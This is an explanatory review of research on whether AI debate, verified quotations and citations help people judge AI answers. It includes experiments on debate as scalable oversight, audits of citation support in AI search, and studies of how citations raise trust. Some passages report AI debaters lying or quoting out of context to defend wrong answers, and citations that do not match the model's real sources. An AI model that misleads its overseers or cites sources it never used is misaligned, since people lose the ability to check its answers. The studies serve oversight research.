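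The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Sometimes they had only the story, sometimes they also had extracts for both options, and sometimes they had the extracts and the arguments. Clicking on an extract took them to its place in the story. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best decoy. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments added. On the other questions, judges also did best with the story and extracts, and worst with the story alone.

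So the extracts helped, even though the people who chose them were trying to win. Both options had a defender, and judges could see any extract in context with one click. The arguments gave no further help. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

Judges were also more likely to choose an option when it had more quotations, which a system can easily supply. Each additional quotation raised the likelihood by 2.8 percentage points without arguments and 4.2 points with them.

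The arguments might have failed because the writers never answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, in which writers could include new extracts. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, and let them abstain. When judges saw the story and the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%. When they also saw the first arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. The counter-arguments barely changed these figures, and none of the differences was reliable. When the researchers raised the penalty for mistakes, judges abstained more and were wrong about 13% of the time, with or without arguments.

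One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, who typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument included a line this writer had left out, in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

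On average the replies did not help, though a reply like that one should. The researchers also rated a sample of the arguments out of 10, and those for wrong answers averaged 7.2, almost as high as the 7.5 for right answers. Writers defending a wrong answer sometimes took facts out of context or lied. Two-sided explanations had a similar weakness in Si and colleagues' experiment, where ChatGPT argued well for false claims.

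### Opponents who can quote what is missing

In two later studies, the judges could not read the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection, with debaters drawn mostly from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the extracts they chose, which the software certified as verbatim. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

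Other judges questioned a single expert, who had twice the space and a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 sessions with one expert. The single experts quoted more of the story, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% in the debates, but those defending a wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues classified the judges' mistakes, about 25 with a single expert and about 25 in debates. In 52% of the single-expert mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an expert who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence without being asked, but in 46% of the debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence.

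When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, having an opponent made no difference. Judges were right 78% of the time with debates and 80% with one expert. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between language models by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model pick the most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story and labelled it as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one expert and 88% with a debate. Letting them ask questions during the debate did not improve their accuracy.

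Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguments, this time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As single experts became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the experts improved most at defending wrong answers. Debaters improved most at defending right answers, so the judge's accuracy rose with their persuasiveness. If this holds for human judges, training a system to persuade people is dangerous when it alone chooses the quotations, but may be useful when an opponent can reply.

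The four experiments gave judges very different things to work with:

| | Access to the story | Could judges ask questions? | Right with arguments for both answers | Right in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | No | 71.7% | 73.3% (extracts for both answers) |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | Up to 5 minutes | No | 72.2% | 74.8% (extracts for both answers) |
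| Michael and colleagues | None | Yes | 84% | 74% (one expert) |
| Khan and colleagues | None | In some debates | 88% | 78% (one expert) |

The figures for one round cover only the half of the questions described earlier, and the figures with replies count abstentions as neither right nor wrong. The judges also differed in training and pay, so comparisons between rows mean little.

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison groups already had extracts for both answers, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. In the two later studies, the comparison group heard from only one side, so the opponent added new quotations as well as new arguments. No human judges in those studies saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the quotations alone may account for much of the gain. An opponent also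 helps more when the judge can't look up the context. Someone reading a chatbot's answer with a quotation has no opponent, and sees the context only if they open the source.

The improvement also depends on someone checking the quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Even with verification, the most common cause of mistakes in their debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

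### Real sources and real beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people's judgements of claims about COVID-19, on which they already have opinions, unlike a made-up story. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of them. GPT-4o received relevant reference sources and argued with citations, either as two opposing debaters or as a single adviser who was right about half the time. Over 448 sessions for each method, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

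In the published counts, before hearing from the single adviser, people already agreed with the position it would defend in 62% of the sessions where that position was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards, they accepted 84% of its right positions and 63% of its wrong ones. Discernment (d′) barely changed, from about 0.6 to 0.7, while the acceptance tendency (c) went from about 0 to −0.66. The break-even accuracy was about 52%, so an adviser that was usually right would have improved people's decisions overall while still persuading them to accept many of its wrong positions. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they gave it up half the time.

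Adding an opposing adviser helped people who started with the right answer to keep it, but mainly those with mainstream views. People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the two methods did not differ reliably.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates in which the debaters had no source text to quote. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard a single adviser.

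People did improve, but they still scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing, and those who saw a debate happened to start lower. Scores in the debates with verified quotations were higher, at 84% and 88%, as one would expect if much of the benefit of debate comes from checkable evidence. But Carro and colleagues also set up their experiment so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic, which made the task harder.

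People's own knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic studies of simple ways for people to check AI answers. They found that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. The experiments with unfamiliar stories largely avoid this problem. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, 91% of judges began within five percentage points of complete uncertainty.

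Even honest debaters have some choice in what they present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that even if a debate reaches the correct verdict and every report is accurate, what else the transcript conveys can still vary. The way a debater frames true evidence can affect how people interpret it and what they conclude.

A simpler option is to show the evidence without the system's argument for its answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Someone or something still has to select that evidence, but people no longer see a verdict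 they can simply accept.

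## Whether a cited source supports the answer, and whether the answer is true

A reader who opens a cited page can check whether it supports the answer, but that doesn't show whether the answer is true. The page may repeat a common mistake, or the answer may be correct even though the page never mentions the point.

### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a widely used definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They call a statement *attributable to identified sources* if an ordinary reader who knows the context would agree that the statement holds according to the source. The reader must first be able to tell what the statement means, including whom a word such as "she" refers to, and the source must then support all of it.

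The context of a quotation can change whether it supports an answer. GopherCite's quotation about Red Bull and wings does not support the claim that the drink makes people grow wings, because it comes from a page about the slogan, and nobody who read that page would take the quotation literally.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so people can apply it without knowing the subject. An answer can therefore be true or false whether or not its source supports it, which gives four combinations. Two of the examples below are claims from the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, reported in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The strawberry and *Office* examples come from the experiments with GopherCite and with spoken answers.

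| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. The cited article reports the win. | Strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The cited page contains the same mistake. |
| **The source does not support it** | Oscar Nuñez plays Oscar in *The Office*. The passage describes him only as an actor and comedian. | Artemis II orbits the Moon. A cited page explains that it loops around the Moon without entering orbit. |

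A reader who opens the source can catch the Artemis error, because the page gives a different fact. Opening the source doesn't reveal the strawberry error, and may leave the reader more convinced of the wrong answer. In the *The Office* example, a reader who accepts only answers that the source supports will reject a correct one.

Often the source neither confirms nor contradicts the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's summary advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. A parent who read the pages would learn that they didn't support the advice, but not whether to follow it.

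Correct answers without support may be very common. The company Oumi tested Google's summaries for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches, using a standard set of factual questions. According to The Decoder, about 91% of the answers were correct in February 2026, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% in October 2025. A page counted as support only if it backed the information completely, according to an extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

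On those figures, about 40% of all answers were correct and supported, 51% were correct but unsupported, and 9% were wrong. A reader who rejected every unsupported answer would reject more than half of the correct ones. Missing support would be a weak sign of error, because even if every wrong answer lacked support, only 15% of unsupported answers would be wrong, compared with 9% of all answers.

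### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually report two rates. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose a chatbot describes a museum in four sentences (the example is invented):

| Statement | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
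| The museum opened in 1987. | A, B | A gives this date. B is about another museum. | Yes |
| Children enter free. | A | A offers free entry to children under six. | No |
| It closes on Mondays. | None | | No |
| It owns 400 clocks. | C, D | Both give this number. | Yes |

Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their statements, so citation precision is 60%. Dropping the link to page B would raise precision to 75% and leave recall unchanged. A chatbot could also score 100% on both by mentioning only the clocks. The museum may well close on Mondays, but neither rate measures whether it does.

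Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) provided the early baseline in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of statements were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). When two pages each backed part of a statement and together backed all of it, both citations counted as supporting it.

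### From missing pages to missing support

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested the more basic ability of AI search tools to identify a source. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

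FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the eight tools the Tow Center tested got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity was wrong on 37%. Grok 3 did worst, at 94%, according to Search Engine Land. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. These figures aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' rates, because the Tow Center started from a known text and asked the tools where it came from.

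The largest recent measurement covers support itself. In a dataset called CiteTrace, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They collected the answers in March and April 2026 and downloaded the cited pages. This gave them 761,495 pairs, each made up of one or two sentences from an answer and the page cited for them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the pairs into five levels:

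| Level | How the answer relates to the page | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim. | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer is more certain or more general than the page. | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite. | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but in another context. | 6.1% |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page. | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues' main figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their source, combines the last two levels. In most of these cases the page lacks the claim, so "distort" is an odd word. They also left out claims that the page contradicts or states more cautiously, reasoning that a reader could at least find the relevant passage. Under a stricter standard, which requires the page to fully support the claim, 38.8% of the citations fail.

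The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini, both since superseded. Among companies, OpenAI and xAI had the highest rates, at 43.8% and 41.6%. Some of the gap between models may come from how Seo and colleagues matched text to citations. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, so a citation meant only for the second sentence could fail because of the first. For Anthropic and Google, they used the block of text that the company's interface had linked to the source.

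Long answers with many citations are likely to include a bad one. Only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed, but its answers averaged 12.7 citations, and 62.9% of them contained at least one failure. If failures were spread evenly and independently, the figure would be about 83%, so bad citations seem to cluster in certain answers. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations pointed to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached.

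### Two audits of Google's summaries

Xu and colleagues found a much lower failure rate. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced a summary. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the summaries into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the text of all the pages its summary cited. It found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) did not appear on the pages. The pages contradicted another 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%.

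Even 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues could not read social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the researchers could download them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. On the other hand, the researchers counted a claim as supported if any of the cited pages supported it. The median summary cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open several to find the right one.

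Agnoli and colleagues got a very different result when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. A program called HallOumi found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check, or 56.7% after correcting for its mistakes. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation at all. Citation recall counts those as failures, which lowers the corrected figure to about 40% of statements, below Liu and colleagues' average from 2023.

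| | What the checker compared | Share without support |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | One or two sentences with the page cited for them | 30.6% of citations |
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim with every page its summary cited | 11.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Each cited statement with its cited pages | 52.9% of statements (43.3% corrected) |

Subject matter alone can't explain the difference between the two audits of Google. Health was Xu and colleagues' best category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 summaries. Their searches were short and often about sports or entertainment, while the other audit's health questions averaged 44 words and sometimes ran over several turns of a conversation. But even for the simplest group of those questions, support reached only 52.2%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the checking programs and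 from how each team matched claims to pages.

### How far to trust automated judges

All three teams relied on programs to judge whether sources supported the answers, because there were hundreds of thousands of pages, too many for people to read. Each team also had people check a sample, with uneven results.

Agnoli and colleagues compared the program HallOumi with human coders in judging whether 100 statements were supported. The coders found support for 67. HallOumi marked 51 of those 67 as supported (76%) and wrongly marked 3 of the other 33 as supported (9%).

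These error rates make it possible to correct the overall result. If t is the true share of supported statements, the program should pass

0.76t + 0.09(1 − t)

of them. It passed 47.1%, which makes t about 57%, matching the published correction. But 100 statements are too few to fix the error rates precisely, and the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 69%. According to Agnoli and colleagues, Oumi's test for the *New York Times* used the same program, so its 56% of correct answers without support is probably too high as well.

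HallOumi would also be a poor guide to individual statements. The people found support for 16 of the 46 statements it marked as unsupported, so about a third of warnings based on its labels would mislead readers.

People confirmed 98 of 100 verdicts from Xu and colleagues' checker, which makes it look far better, but the sample had only 20 verdicts for each of five labels. If the checker were wrong about one in ten of the claims it called clearly supported, a sample of 20 would still contain at most one mistake about 39% of the time. If those misjudged claims had no support at all, the share of unsupported claims would be nearly 20% instead of 11%. People also judged each claim against the references that the program had matched to it, so they might have missed support elsewhere that the program had overlooked. A separate check found that the program missed about 17% of the facts when splitting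 summaries into claims.

GPT-4o mini, the judge for CiteTrace, agreed with the majority of three people on 90.5% of 200 pairs, which is good for a task on which people sometimes disagree. The sample was chosen to include many rare cases, so the figure may not hold for ordinary citations. Programs like these are useful for comparing systems under the same conditions, but comparing rates from different teams' programs is not very informative.

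### Suitable sources

Better sources are the main protection when the cited page contains the same mistake as the answer, as in the strawberry example. Seo and colleagues measured source quality separately from whether the page supported the answer. They sorted pages by subject and type of publisher, then scored each combination from 1 to 5 using a table they had checked with ten specialists in each subject. On medical topics, a government health page scores 5 and a personal blog scores 1. Forums score 1 on law but 5 on programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow are the usual authority.

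By this measure, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources (scores of 1 or 2). The rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance and 21.1% elsewhere. The scores apply to kinds of publisher rather than individual pages, so a careful blog post by a specialist doctor counts as unsuitable and an outdated government page counts as suitable. Other measures give different results. Seo and colleagues judged only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations unsuitable, whereas Popular Science reports a March 2026 study in which the same model used reliable sources 71.4% of the time, according to a media fact-checking database.

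The two audits of Google seem to disagree about source quality because they compared the sources cited in its summaries with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using combined credibility ratings. Cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for everything on the first page of results and 0.75 for the top three links. Agnoli and colleagues compared the cited pages with only the top five results, which did better on four of six quality criteria, by small margins. Google's summaries therefore draw on better sources than a typical first-page link, but probably not better than the top few links, which people are most likely to read.

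A source can be suitable for a question without supporting the answer that cites it. In CiteTrace, OpenAI's models chose the most suitable sources but had the highest rate of unsupported citations, while Anthropic's had the lowest rate of unsupported citations but chose unsuitable sources 31.3% of the time. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the comparison covers only five companies, so it could just as well be a coincidence of how two of them built their search systems. Either way, a link to a government website isn't enough to show that the website contains the claim.

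The same answer can also come with different sources. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health and had no unsupported citations, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations were unsupported.

### Citations attached to a finished answer

Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's health summaries against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They found almost no correlation between how well the cited pages supported a summary and how accurate it was (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). One would expect better-supported answers to be more accurate if models drew their answers from the pages they cite. Summaries without any citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

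One explanation is that the model answers largely from what it learned in training and then finds pages to go with the answer. Agnoli and colleagues could not test this, and they note that the pages may be out of date. Errors in measuring support would also hide a real link between support and accuracy, and HallOumi's judgments differed from people's on about a fifth of statements. Among shorter questions, better support went with slightly higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.06.

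In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to study how it cites sources. They call a citation *correct* if the source backs the claim, and *faithful* if the model actually used the source to produce the claim. For example, a model might recall a drug interaction from its training and cite a document that happens to confirm it. That citation would be correct but unfaithful, and a reader could not tell from the text alone that the model hadn't used the document.

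They gave the model the same question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated fact. The instructions were to cite the document only for information taken from it. After naming the capital, the model could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss then copied the internal state of one part of the network from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*, and measured how the model's preference for the bracket changed:

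score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures the strength of the preference for a bracket over a full stop. A score of 0 means the copied part made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the tendency to cite.

Several parts of the network jointly controlled citing. Early in the network, the model matched the name "Uganda" in the question with the same name in the document. The question was worded identically in both runs, yet copying the internal state at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many parts in the middle of the network then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single part typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The internal state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive, though one might expect it to contain a sign that the model had used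 the document.

Van Dort and Heuss could also make the model cite more or less often. When they strengthened the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, it added more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers hardly changed. Weakening a similar set of parts to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. This suggests that the process that produces citations is at least partly separate from the one that produces the answer. If so, a citation the model produces while writing may be no better a record of where the claim came from than one added by a later search.

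The experiment may make the model's method look cruder than it is. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell when to cite just by matching names. A harder test would use a document that names Uganda but not its capital. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the same parts of the model on questions that required several documents, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, so those parts probably do more than place citations. Larger models with built-in search may work differently.

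A page that played no part in producing an answer can still help a reader judge whether the answer is true. It helps less if the system could easily have found a page that agrees with a wrong answer. Suppose that 90% of answers are correct and that a search finds an agreeing page for 95% of the correct ones. If it also finds one for 60% of the wrong answers, an answer with an agreeing page is about 93% likely to be correct, only slightly more than the original 90%. If it finds one for only 10% of the wrong answers, the likelihood rises to about 99%.

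## Citations as a sign of credibility

Readers often decide whether to believe an answer without opening the page it cites. The citation may still make the answer more believable to them, even though they haven't checked the answer against the source.

### Why an unopened source can persuade

The worry about unopened citations is that readers take a citation as a sign that someone could check the answer. AI systems attach citations to wrong answers as well as correct ones, so citations make readers who don't open the page more likely to believe both. If this is right, citations should raise H and F together, lowering the threshold for acceptance (c) without improving discernment (d′).

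The first premise makes sense for human authors because anyone who checks a source can discover a false citation, which damages the author's reputation. This risk gives authors a reason to cite honestly, so readers can reasonably trust a citation they never look up. A chatbot faces no such risk and may add citations to every reply simply as part of its format.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) connect the idea that citations signal credibility to two theories. The first is the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. On this view, being able to check an answer can raise trust even among people who never check. The second is social proof, the tendency to believe what others seem to endorse. A cited website looks like a second source that supports the chatbot's answer.

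In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in a web browser to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. The students talked through their thinking. In most cases the presence of citations was enough to satisfy them, especially when the answer seemed plausible. One said they would not "go the extra step" of opening the cited page if the answer already gave the information they needed. Seymour and colleagues call citations low-effort "markers of veracity", and suggest that students bring this habit from academic papers, where they expect references to be accurate.

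One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. Copilot cited a page that the student thought was reliable because it came from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student found that it described "Sage and Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. The student still thought the answer was correct, because the excessive bleeding it mentioned sounded like a possible drawback of thyme, but began to wonder whether it was true.

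The interviews recorded beliefs, not how many errors people caught, and 20 students from one university cannot show how common these beliefs are. Seymour and colleagues also argue that citations may never solve the problem of wrong answers, because a model can make the same kind of mistake in a citation as in the answer. The thyme case suggests otherwise, because the answer sounded plausible but anyone who read the cited page could see that the page was irrelevant. The student had no reason to look until the interviewer asked.

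The second premise is hardly in doubt, since the audits in the previous section often found citations without support. The conclusion is harder to establish. To test it, researchers need to show people correct and wrong answers, with and without citations, and record which ones they accept, but most research on citations measures something else.

### Relevant and random citations

Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. For some participants, the program searched Google for the text of the answer and attached the first result or the first five as citations. For others, it attached web addresses from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about cooking. Citations appeared as numbers in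 brackets, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

According to the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. One citation produced nearly all of the increase, and adding four more made no detectable difference.

The results for random citations are less clear. In a statistical model that allowed for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, but still 0.13 points higher than those with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but judging by how widely the ratings varied, a gap of 0.13 could easily be chance. The model also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although they came from only 303 people,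 so all these differences are less certain than they look.

It is also unclear why answers with random citations scored lower than answers with relevant ones. Participants could tell the two kinds of citation apart only by holding the mouse over a number, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they checked random citations, they gave the answers an average score of 7.55. That is not low enough for so few answers to explain much of the 0.27-point gap. Much of the gap may instead reflect differences between the 87 people who received random citations and the 110 who received relevant ones.

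Ding and colleagues measured how much people trusted the answers, not how well they caught errors. The researchers did not record whether the answers were correct, so some of the additional trust may have been justified.

### Why people who check report less trust

People who checked citations also gave lower trust ratings. Checking may have made them more suspicious, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted, as the theory of trust as not monitoring predicts. Ding and colleagues describe the result as a decrease in trust when participants checked, which suggests the first explanation. But their statistical model uses trust to predict checking, and it found about 0.06 more checks for an answer rated one point lower, which fits either explanation.

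Something else, such as a difficult question, could also make people both unsure of the answer and more inclined to check it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the participants chose when to check.

In the supplement, participants' ratings for the three questions after a check did not differ significantly from their ratings for the three questions before it, even when the citation was random. So checking doesn't seem to have reduced trust in the chatbot for long. It might still have reduced trust in the answer they checked, but participants rated each answer only once, so there is no earlier rating to compare.

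"Checking" here also meant only seeing a web address, not reading the page. To measure how checking affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign who checks and vary whether the page supports the answer. Checking should raise trust when the page supports the answer and lower it when the page contradicts the answer, so checking may not have a single effect on trust.

### The same answer with a bad link

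A much larger experiment kept the answers the same and changed only what appeared with them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 people, roughly representative of American adults, nine answers each from Google's AI search. The questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. About 800 people saw the answers without references, and a similar number saw the same text with links they could open. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and whether they would share it with a friend.

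References increased trust and willingness to share. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and left the text unchanged, the references almost certainly caused the increase. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree and people who did not work in technology. When Li and Aral analysed the nine topics separately, the effect was statistically reliable for only three: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation.

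People trusted the same text more when the researchers presented it as an ordinary search result than when they said AI had written it. Highlighting uncertain statements, alone or together with certain ones, also reduced trust.

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also showed some participants a version with one reference replaced by a broken, invalid or invented one. Trust did not differ detectably between the two versions. Li and Aral conclude that a "veneer of rigor" creates trust even when the references are bad.

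This finding is less surprising than it sounds. The text and the remaining references were the same, so people who didn't open the bad link had almost no reason to respond differently. The researchers didn't change the other two answers because Google's originals already had invented references, so the "valid" version contained some too. An answer with one broken link may also still be correct.

The experiment gives good evidence that visible references increase trust, but not that they increase trust in wrong answers as much as in correct ones. Each question had only one answer, so the experiment could not compare correct and wrong versions. Participants also did not accept or reject answers.

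### Votes for more citations

People also tend to prefer answers with more citations when they choose between chatbots. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where anyone could put a question to two unnamed AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes from users in 136 countries.

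They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each competitor from the results of paired contests. They extended it to include features of the answers, such as the number of citations. In simplified form, the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd)).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two AI systems, d is how many more citations answer A has than answer B, on a standardised scale, and β, estimated at 0.209, measures how strongly citations are associated with winning votes. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in d would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. Longer answers also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, which corresponds to a chance of about 58%.

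The researchers then had a language model compare claims with their cited pages in about 800 conversations. Winning was associated with the number of claims that had a supporting citation (0.29), but also with the number that had an irrelevant citation (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

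Citations may not explain the votes, though. Longer answers have room for more citations, and systems that search more widely cite more pages and have more material to write from. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Their "irrelevant" category also includes tangentially related pages and claims that go slightly beyond the source, which users might still find useful.

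Users tended to favour answers that cited programming sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are broad and sometimes out of date. So some users may have looked at the names of the sources, even if they did not read the pages.

The votes measure preference. Only 19% of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like advice, analysis or creative writing, where there may be no single correct answer. But the preference matters if developers train models on such votes, because a model could win more of them by adding citations whether or not they support its claims. Nakano and colleagues similarly feared that WebGPT would learn to choose persuasive references.

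### Tests with correct and wrong answers

The study that comes closest to measuring error detection found no effect of sources. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, asked 96 crowdworkers to rate answers to ten questions. One question was how to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the wrong one recommended Penedès in Spain, where nobody makes Malbec. For each answer, some workers saw a source, which they could open, and others did not.

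Workers rated each answer's factual correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction with it. Showing a source made no detectable difference to any of these ratings, whether the answer was correct or wrong. This suggests that citations don't always make answers more believable.

Workers did little better at noticing the errors. Łajewska and colleagues report that correctness did not significantly affect the ratings, but their own table shows a 1.4% probability that a difference this large in perceived correctness would arise by chance, which is below their 5% threshold. Even if the effect was real, it was tiny. Most ratings were near the top of the four-point scale, even though the researchers had inserted errors they considered easy to detect.

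The design limits what the result can show about source quality. Correct answers came with a valid source or none, and wrong answers came with an invalid source or none. The researchers varied whether an answer had a source independently of its correctness, but a source's validity always depended on whether the answer was correct. No worker saw a correct answer with an invalid source, or a wrong answer with a source that repeated the mistake. Each of the four combinations also received only about 240 ratings, so the study could have missed a small effect.

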